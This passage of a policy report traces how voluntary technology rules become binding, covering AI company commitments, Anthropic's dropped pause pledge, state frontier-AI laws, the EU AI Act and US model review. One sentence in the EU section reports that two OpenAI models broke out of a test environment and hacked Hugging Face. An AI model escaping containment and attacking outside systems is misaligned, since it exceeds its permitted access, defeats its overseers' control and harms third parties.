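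The president cannot introduce a bill, and no member of Congress sponsored the draft. Republicans controlled both chambers, and industry analysts quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *White House proposes broad consumer-data privacy bill* did not expect them to pass it. A law firm's commentary, *President's Controversial Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act Informs Federal Privacy Dialogue*, called the draft "almost certainly a non-starter". Democrats preferred their own versions. Senator Edward Markey announced one, and JD Supra's *Privacy bills abound in Congress* reports that Senator Robert Menendez responded with another. PolitiFact's review of Obama's campaign promises later attributed his failure to secure a general standard for protecting personal data to an unwilling Congress.

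### Did budgets and purchasing make the difference?

Liu attributes the contrast to what the government controlled. The president could give orders to federal agencies, OMB could examine their spending, and the government could set terms for its contractors. The government had no such power over how Facebook or Google used consumer data, so the privacy principles needed a law. Liu recommends the cybersecurity route for AI, starting from the voluntary review of new models in a June 2026 executive order.

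This account explains well who became bound, but it explains less well why one effort succeeded and the other failed, because the two ended up binding different people. The Cybersecurity Framework was written for private companies, and it did no better at binding them than the privacy principles did. The administration also could not have copied the cybersecurity route by applying its privacy principles to agencies first, because the Privacy Act of 1974 already governed how agencies handle personal data.

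The rules also differed in how they affected businesses. A bank can follow the Cybersecurity Framework without changing how it makes money, and can choose how fully to adopt it. Limits on collecting and using personal data threaten the income of companies that sell targeted advertising, a powerful industry that would have resisted them whatever approach the government chose.

California is a better test, because it had no more purchasing power over Facebook than Washington did. A campaigner there had gathered enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the November 2018 ballot, and offered to withdraw it if lawmakers first passed an acceptable law. They did so in June, about a week after the final bill appeared, and the law took effect in 2020. Rules can therefore become binding without government control over budgets and purchasing. That control lets an administration act without a legislature,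 but the California campaigner forced the legislature to act by threatening a ballot measure that companies liked even less than the bill.

### What makes somebody act

Accidents are the best-known trigger. Wildeford cites the 1911 dam collapse at Austin, Pennsylvania, which killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. But the 2015 privacy draft failed soon after well-publicised hacks at Sony Pictures, Target and the insurer Anthem. A few months later the government disclosed that intruders had stolen records on about 21.5 million people from its own personnel office. Congress could not agree on how to respond to the company hacks, whereas the president could order his own agencies to change. An accident creates demand for action, but it does not provide an agreed rule or an official with the power to impose it. Wildeford points out that accidents are also a poor trigger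 for technologies whose first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

Established firms sometimes ask for a law, as the large DNA suppliers did, so that competitors have to bear the same costs. In September 2019, more than a year after California passed its privacy law, the heads of 51 large American companies asked Congress for a national one. They wanted a single rule to replace the different state rules, though not necessarily a stricter one. Such a request shows that an industry would accept some law, but not how much that law would restrain it.

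An administration's support is enough when it has the authority to act alone. Obama supported both cybersecurity guidance and privacy legislation, but only the guidance could advance without Congress.

These triggers affect the step from a voluntary rule to a binding one. Loke studied an earlier step, when private actors write the voluntary rules. Loke collected 20 possible examples, spent one or two hours on each, and scored them on whether private actors led, whether the problem affected outsiders, and whether it involved a technology. Seven seemed similar to AI development, and Loke dropped one for lack of information. The remaining six were nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940, recombinant DNA, attempts by biology journals to restrict dangerous publications, synthetic biology, DNA suppliers and nanotechnology.

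Loke judged the first two the most successful. In the nuclear case, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. The turning point came when Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons. The National Academy of Sciences then organised a programme to filter sensitive papers, with the journals' support.

Five factors seemed to make such efforts more likely:

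- The danger was easy to see.
- The government seemed likely to step in.
- The field was small.
- Journals or large customers supported the rules. Big drug companies, for example, pressed DNA suppliers to screen orders.
- Eminent scientists backed them.

Loke warns that the scores are subjective, the cases are few and mostly from biotechnology, and the importance of each factor is hard to judge. The threat of regulation seemed to be absent from Szilard's case, one of the two strongest. Loke looked only for cases where people had tried to govern themselves, so the study cannot show how often the same conditions produced no attempt. It is more useful as a list of things to look for than as evidence about causes.

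### Physical goods and information

Every route to a binding rule depends on someone being able to withhold something, which is easier with objects than with ideas. Vermeer compared four technologies for RAND.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, as of the 1970s |
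| Hard to enter the field | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Nuclear technology shows the advantage most clearly. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten states have acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Governments also tried to keep the knowledge secret, but they could not recover a secret once it was out, and determined scientists could work things out for themselves. Controls therefore concentrated on nuclear material, weapons tests and missiles, which inspectors can monitor. The internet's technical rules, by contrast, stayed largely in private hands. Its main standards body once refused a US request to change the protocols to allow lawful government access to communications. The government got some control by regulating the physical equipment.

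Vermeer also attributes success to agreement on what the rules were for and to cooperation between government and private groups. Encryption had neither by the 1990s, so its failure fits all three explanations. Physical control was also not enough for embryo editing, even though the procedure requires a clinic. Vermeer chose the four technologies mainly because people were already proposing them as models for governing AI, so they are not a representative sample.

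### Rules that lapse and rules that freeze

Binding rules can also be withdrawn. Rules that rest on a president's signature are the easiest to lose. A 2025 order, for example, halted the first federal screening framework for DNA suppliers. OMB has likewise rescinded and replaced its 2024 rules on how agencies use AI. Some withdrawals only clear out outdated rules. According to *M-17-26*, OMB dropped five memoranda on computer security in 2017, one of them from 1999, because a newer law and later guidance had superseded them.

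A rule can also become weaker when it becomes official, as Loke notes about the government's first guidance for DNA suppliers. The official version can then lower expectations, because a firm that follows it can say it has done what the government asked.

The opposite danger is that a law fixes an early code in place while the voluntary version keeps improving. In 1971 the new federal workplace safety agency adopted exposure limits for several hundred chemicals, most of them from a list that a professional association had published in 1968. The association kept revising its list. The agency tried to update its limits in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out the new ones in 1992. Most of the legal limits still date from 1968, so companies that only obeyed the law fell behind the association's recommendations.

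Careful wording can reduce this problem. The 2017 cybersecurity order requires agencies to use NIST's framework "or any successor document", so the requirement extended to NIST's 2018 and 2024 revisions without a new order. This wording is fairly safe because NIST is a federal agency. If a law required companies to follow whatever a trade association wrote next, the association could change the law by changing its code. FINRA's rules avoid this because the SEC has to approve most of them.

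## Voluntary commitments by AI developers

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and publish their limits. By August 2026, officials in California and the European Union could fine developers that broke rules on the same subjects. That was quick, but lawmakers mostly adopted practices that the large companies already claimed to follow. The most demanding promise, Anthropic's commitment to stop development if its safeguards fell behind, lasted less than two and a half years, and no law has replaced it.

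### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe how the companies signed in three waves. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI came first, eight more followed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their eight commitments included red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and marking AI-generated sound and images. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer.

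The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company well behind the leaders could sign it and have no obligations under it for years. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable AI models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments. It has no legal power over its members, and developers are not required to join.

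In September 2023 Anthropic published the first company safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised governments that they would each publish one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a level they themselves had defined as intolerable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists twenty signatories and places the Seoul commitments among the lightest of the nine.

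### How far the companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company scored a point only if it had itself published evidence by 31 December 2024 that it had done what the indicator required. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

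| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 16 | 53.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13.3 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and none scored full marks. The paper reports the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in its summary and 22.9 per cent in its results. Only the lower figure is possible, because the other five companies scored at most two points out of three, which limits the average to 20.8 per cent.

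The average score was highest for marking AI-generated sound and images, at 92.2 per cent, but half the companies got the points automatically because they made no models that produce either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. No company met the indicator on helping citizens to understand the technology.

These scores measure the evidence companies published, which may not match what they did. The companies had promised to publish information only under the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reasons not to describe how they protect their model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points. The study also cannot show whether the companies would have done the same without signing.

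The lead of Forum members suggests that membership may help, unlike in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, where members improved more slowly than non-members. But the Forum's members are also among the largest AI developers. Wang and colleagues also gave most of the companies that scored on sharing risk information the point because they belonged to the Forum, so some of the lead is built into the measure.

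### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a set of if-then rules. If tests showed that a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and release.

The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any case where a competitor was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

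On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pause. Part of the reason, an executive told Time, was that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
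- Governments had acted slowly, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

A pause rule also gave Anthropic a reason to decide that a model had not reached the threshold for a pause. The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and lists stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It will also try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are better and cost about the same.

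Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worried that companies which had copied the original policy would now weaken their own. They also pointed out that Anthropic largely reports on itself, and that it should push harder for regulation if the problem is collective. They later saw the change more positively, because an honest policy seemed better than a promise the company would not keep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that all AI companies' safety promises are worthless.

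The reversal fits the free-rider problem better than it fits the idea that technology outran its institutions. Only a handful of companies were training models at this level in February 2026, so Anthropic was not overwhelmed by newcomers, but its rivals could avoid the burden it was bearing. In Han and colleagues' race model, a promise binds only if both developers sign it, but Anthropic had made its promise alone. The case also gives some support to the threat-of-regulation explanation, since Anthropic mentioned the lack of government action, although the influence of that inaction cannot be separated from that of competition.

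Voluntary rules are easy to revise, which Collingridge would have counted as an advantage, but this also means that outsiders cannot rely on any version for long. By 26 May 2026, Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy.

### State laws

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that sold computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. He commissioned an expert study, published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025). According to CSIS, the report emphasises transparency and testing by independent experts.

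Newsom signed a much lighter law, SB 53, in September 2025, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. In July, legislators had added a requirement for an outside evaluator, but they later removed it. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do.

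New York followed with the RAISE Act, which its governor signed in December 2025 and then weakened. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones up to $3 million instead of $30 million. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 but kept the outside audits that the other two had dropped (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, an independent auditor must examine each large developer every year, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the result.

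| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | Duties from August 2025, penalties from August 2026 |
| Training computation at which the duties on severe risks begin | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same | More than 10^25, or by official designation; other general-purpose models have lighter duties |
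| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, less in an emergency | 72 hours | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Compulsory yearly audit | No | No | Yes | No |

The main duties in all three states apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers are unlikely to build a separate product for each state. Lawmakers quoted by Dougherty (2026) estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market.

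These laws hold a company to a plan that it writes itself. This gives developers a reason to promise little, just as FTC enforcement of privacy statements does for other companies. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties, so its voluntary policy can say more than the law will enforce. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this kind of law on the grounds that detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology and that transparency is the right place to start. The argument is reasonable for a first law, but it would be stronger if the fines were larger. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million for a violation in Europe but only $1 million for a first violation in California.

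The institutions are also very new. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November it opened a portal where developers have to register by 1 January (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

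The White House opposes such state laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to limit some federal funding for states that pass laws deemed burdensome. Earlier that year, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. A year later it began to impose duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are.

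The Act sets the duties in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the detail. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it obeys the Act. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected them to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta declined to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act but lacks a convenient way to prove that it does, a disadvantage that a free rider on a purely voluntary code would not face.

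Until August 2026 nobody could penalise a model provider under the EU's AI Act. Since then the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also restrict a model's access to the market. In July, shortly before these powers began, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

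The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That may be enough to keep track of a few dozen developers, but testing their models is much more work. The EU has delayed the AI Act's rules for certain high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

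### Review or licensing in Washington

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, this led the White House to consider some form of government review before release for the first time under President Trump. Under the resulting Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, a company can voluntarily give the government an unreleased model to assess for up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners. Liu notes that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, and that people working on AI policy immediately asked Congress to make the review mandatory.

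On 12 June the government showed that it could stop a release without a new law. It issued an export-control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models, its most advanced, and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that this is licensing in practice. A company that knows the government can withdraw its product has a strong reason to wait for approval, whatever the order calls the process. The label is disputable because no law requires a company to submit a model, and some developers may never hear from the government. But a normal licensing system also protects applicants, as when a reactor operator can read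 the NRC's criteria and challenge a refusal. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. AI developers may therefore face many of the burdens of licensing with few of its safeguards.

Congress is considering three main proposals, none of which has passed. Transformer compared them in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

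| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm their models do to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

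Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. All three bills go further than the state laws because they include the power to block a model. The MONITOR Act would also make the informal approval of 2026 formal.

### Two ways to measure the spread

Whether any of these rules has arrived in time depends on whether one measures the spread of AI use or of control over the models. More than a billion people use AI, too many for any agency to supervise individually, but most of them use models that run on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. The June directive worked because Anthropic could switch off access for everyone, much as DJI could once ground its customers' drones.

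Open-weight models have no such switch. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download a copy, alter it and remove its safeguards. The best open models now come from China. *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, estimates a gap close to the 90 days that Reuters's source gave for Chinese models. These figures are rough, because an average over standard tests can hide a larger gap on difficult work.

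If open models trail closed ones by about three months, a government that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model has only about that long before somebody can download a similar one. Three years of rule-making would take twelve times as long, so rules for open models have to be in force before a developer publishes the weights. After that, controls have to apply elsewhere, which is one reason AI company heads asked Congress in June 2026 to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

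Training frontier models has spread much less, because it takes very large numbers of specialised chips, data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for the year, according to figures in Fortune's October 2026 article on AI spending. Thomas expects that an American self-regulatory body for frontier developers would have perhaps a dozen members.

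Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At that rate it grows tenfold in two and a half years, so training a model with 10^26 operations would take the same share of new chips as training one with 10^25 operations took two and a half years earlier. This is one reason a fixed threshold covers more models every year, as Kumar and Manning forecast. The revenue test in the state laws slows this expansion, but it also exempts small companies with very capable models from most of the duties.

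| What spreads | Who can still refuse | What ends their control |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models that companies host | The developer and its cloud provider | An open model that does the same job |
| Use of downloaded models | The developer, until it publishes the weights | Publication |
| Ability to train frontier models | Chip makers, data-centre owners, investors | Much cheaper training, or the theft of weights |

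Theft of model weights deserves more attention than it gets. Someone who steals the weights needs neither the chips nor the money that went into training, so one theft would bypass the strongest point of control in the field. Protecting the weights was the White House commitment for which the companies had published the least evidence, though they may well do more than they disclose. Few rules on AI safety would protect the public much if a hostile state or criminal group had its own copy of a frontier model.

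### A FINRA for AI

Thomas argues that the way out of the race is a private body with legal power over every frontier developer. Under this proposal, Congress would create an agency with a role like the SEC's and recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's equivalent of FINRA. Developers above some threshold of computing power, revenue or research spending would have to join and pay fees. The Forum's board would combine industry representatives with independent directors, and staff on loan from the companies would help write technical rules. The agency would review the Forum's rules much as the SEC reviews FINRA's.

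If a new model scored above the limit on a test of its ability to help make biological weapons, the developer would have to run further safety tests before release. If it released the model without running them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer, and the agency could sue if the Forum did nothing. No developer would lose customers by being careful, because its rivals would face the same rule. Such a rule would have removed Anthropic's stated reason for giving up its pause.

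Under other proposals, the government would license private regulators, and companies could choose whether to join. A California bill, SB 813, would have a state commission license "independent verification organizations", which could give the AI companies they approve some protection from lawsuits. In other versions, several bodies compete for members, and the government can withdraw a body's license if it is too lax. All its members would then lose their legal protection, so each would have a reason to watch the others. Competition could also produce better rules than a single body would write.

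Thomas objects that a company can choose not to join, so the race continues, and that a licensed body with only a few members would exert little peer pressure. The reward, protection from lawsuits, may also be worth less to companies in the worst accidents. A catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, and a company that would go bankrupt anyway has less reason to value protection from damages it could not pay.

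Competition law is an obstacle to the FINRA model. It restricts agreements between rivals to delay products, so the Forum could not safely impose a common pause by itself. Thomas sees this as a reason for a statute with an exemption like the one Congress gave brokers. But an exemption would also let a dozen companies agree on rules that suit them. Thomas replies that compliance costs are too small, compared with the billions spent on training, to keep newcomers out. This is convincing for companies at the frontier, but less so for smaller developers if the threshold falls, or for those who publish their models and earn little from them.

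Capture is a greater danger with so few members. NASD had thousands of members and still failed to police dealers who had influence over it, and in Thomas's plan every developer would have a board seat. As safeguards, Thomas proposes independent directors, strong protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene, and points out that a few large companies are easier to watch than thousands of brokers. The plan would then depend on the agency, which would need its own experts to judge rules drafted by the companies' staff. It would also need the final say over rules and penalties, an arrangement that has so far protected FINRA in court.

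The hardest objection to answer concerns foreign developers and those who release their models openly. If Congress made membership a condition of doing business, American companies that sell access to their models would have to join, as brokers have to join FINRA. But an American body could not withhold anything that a Chinese laboratory needs to publish its weights online. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host such a model, but it could not stop people abroad from running it. A compulsory body could therefore end the race among American companies and still leave them worried about a rival three months behind. Thomas's proposal is still better than the present position for harms that come from the most capable models first, provided that its members keep their lead.

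### Does history offer a match?

Some people doubt that older cases can guide AI policy. Vermeer's comparison gives them some support, because frontier AI combines features that the older technologies had separately. Training a model needs rare and expensive equipment, as nuclear power does, but the finished model is easy to copy, like encryption software, and can have a billion users. The biologists of 1974 could measure their hazard within a few years and found it small, but Anthropic's experience with biological tests suggests that AI developers often cannot finish measuring one model's hazards before they have built the next.

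The objection is strong against copying a whole institution, such as NIH's grant conditions, which would have little effect on companies that raise billions themselves. It is weaker against comparing one policy tool at a time. Export controls failed to contain encryption software once people had copies, and they would fail to contain published model weights for the same reason. But they worked on companies in the 1990s and again in June 2026.

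### The four figures for frontier AI

| Figure | Using AI models | Training frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Technology left its first holders | 2022 for hosted models, 2023 for downloadable ones | Not yet, beyond a small group of companies |
| First voluntary rule | 2023 | 2023 |
| First enforceable binding rule | 2026 | 2026 |
| Coverage when that rule took effect | High for hosted models, very low for downloaded copies | Most leading developers outside China |

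The dates in the first row are the release of ChatGPT and the first wide circulation of a strong model's weights, those of Meta's LLaMA. The 2026 date is when California's law took effect and the EU gained the power to impose fines, not when anyone first paid one. The build-up took two and a half to three years, close to the 23 months that NIH needed. The coverage figures are judgements because the laws apply to Chinese developers that do business in California or Europe, but officials have not yet tested whether they can enforce the laws against those developers.
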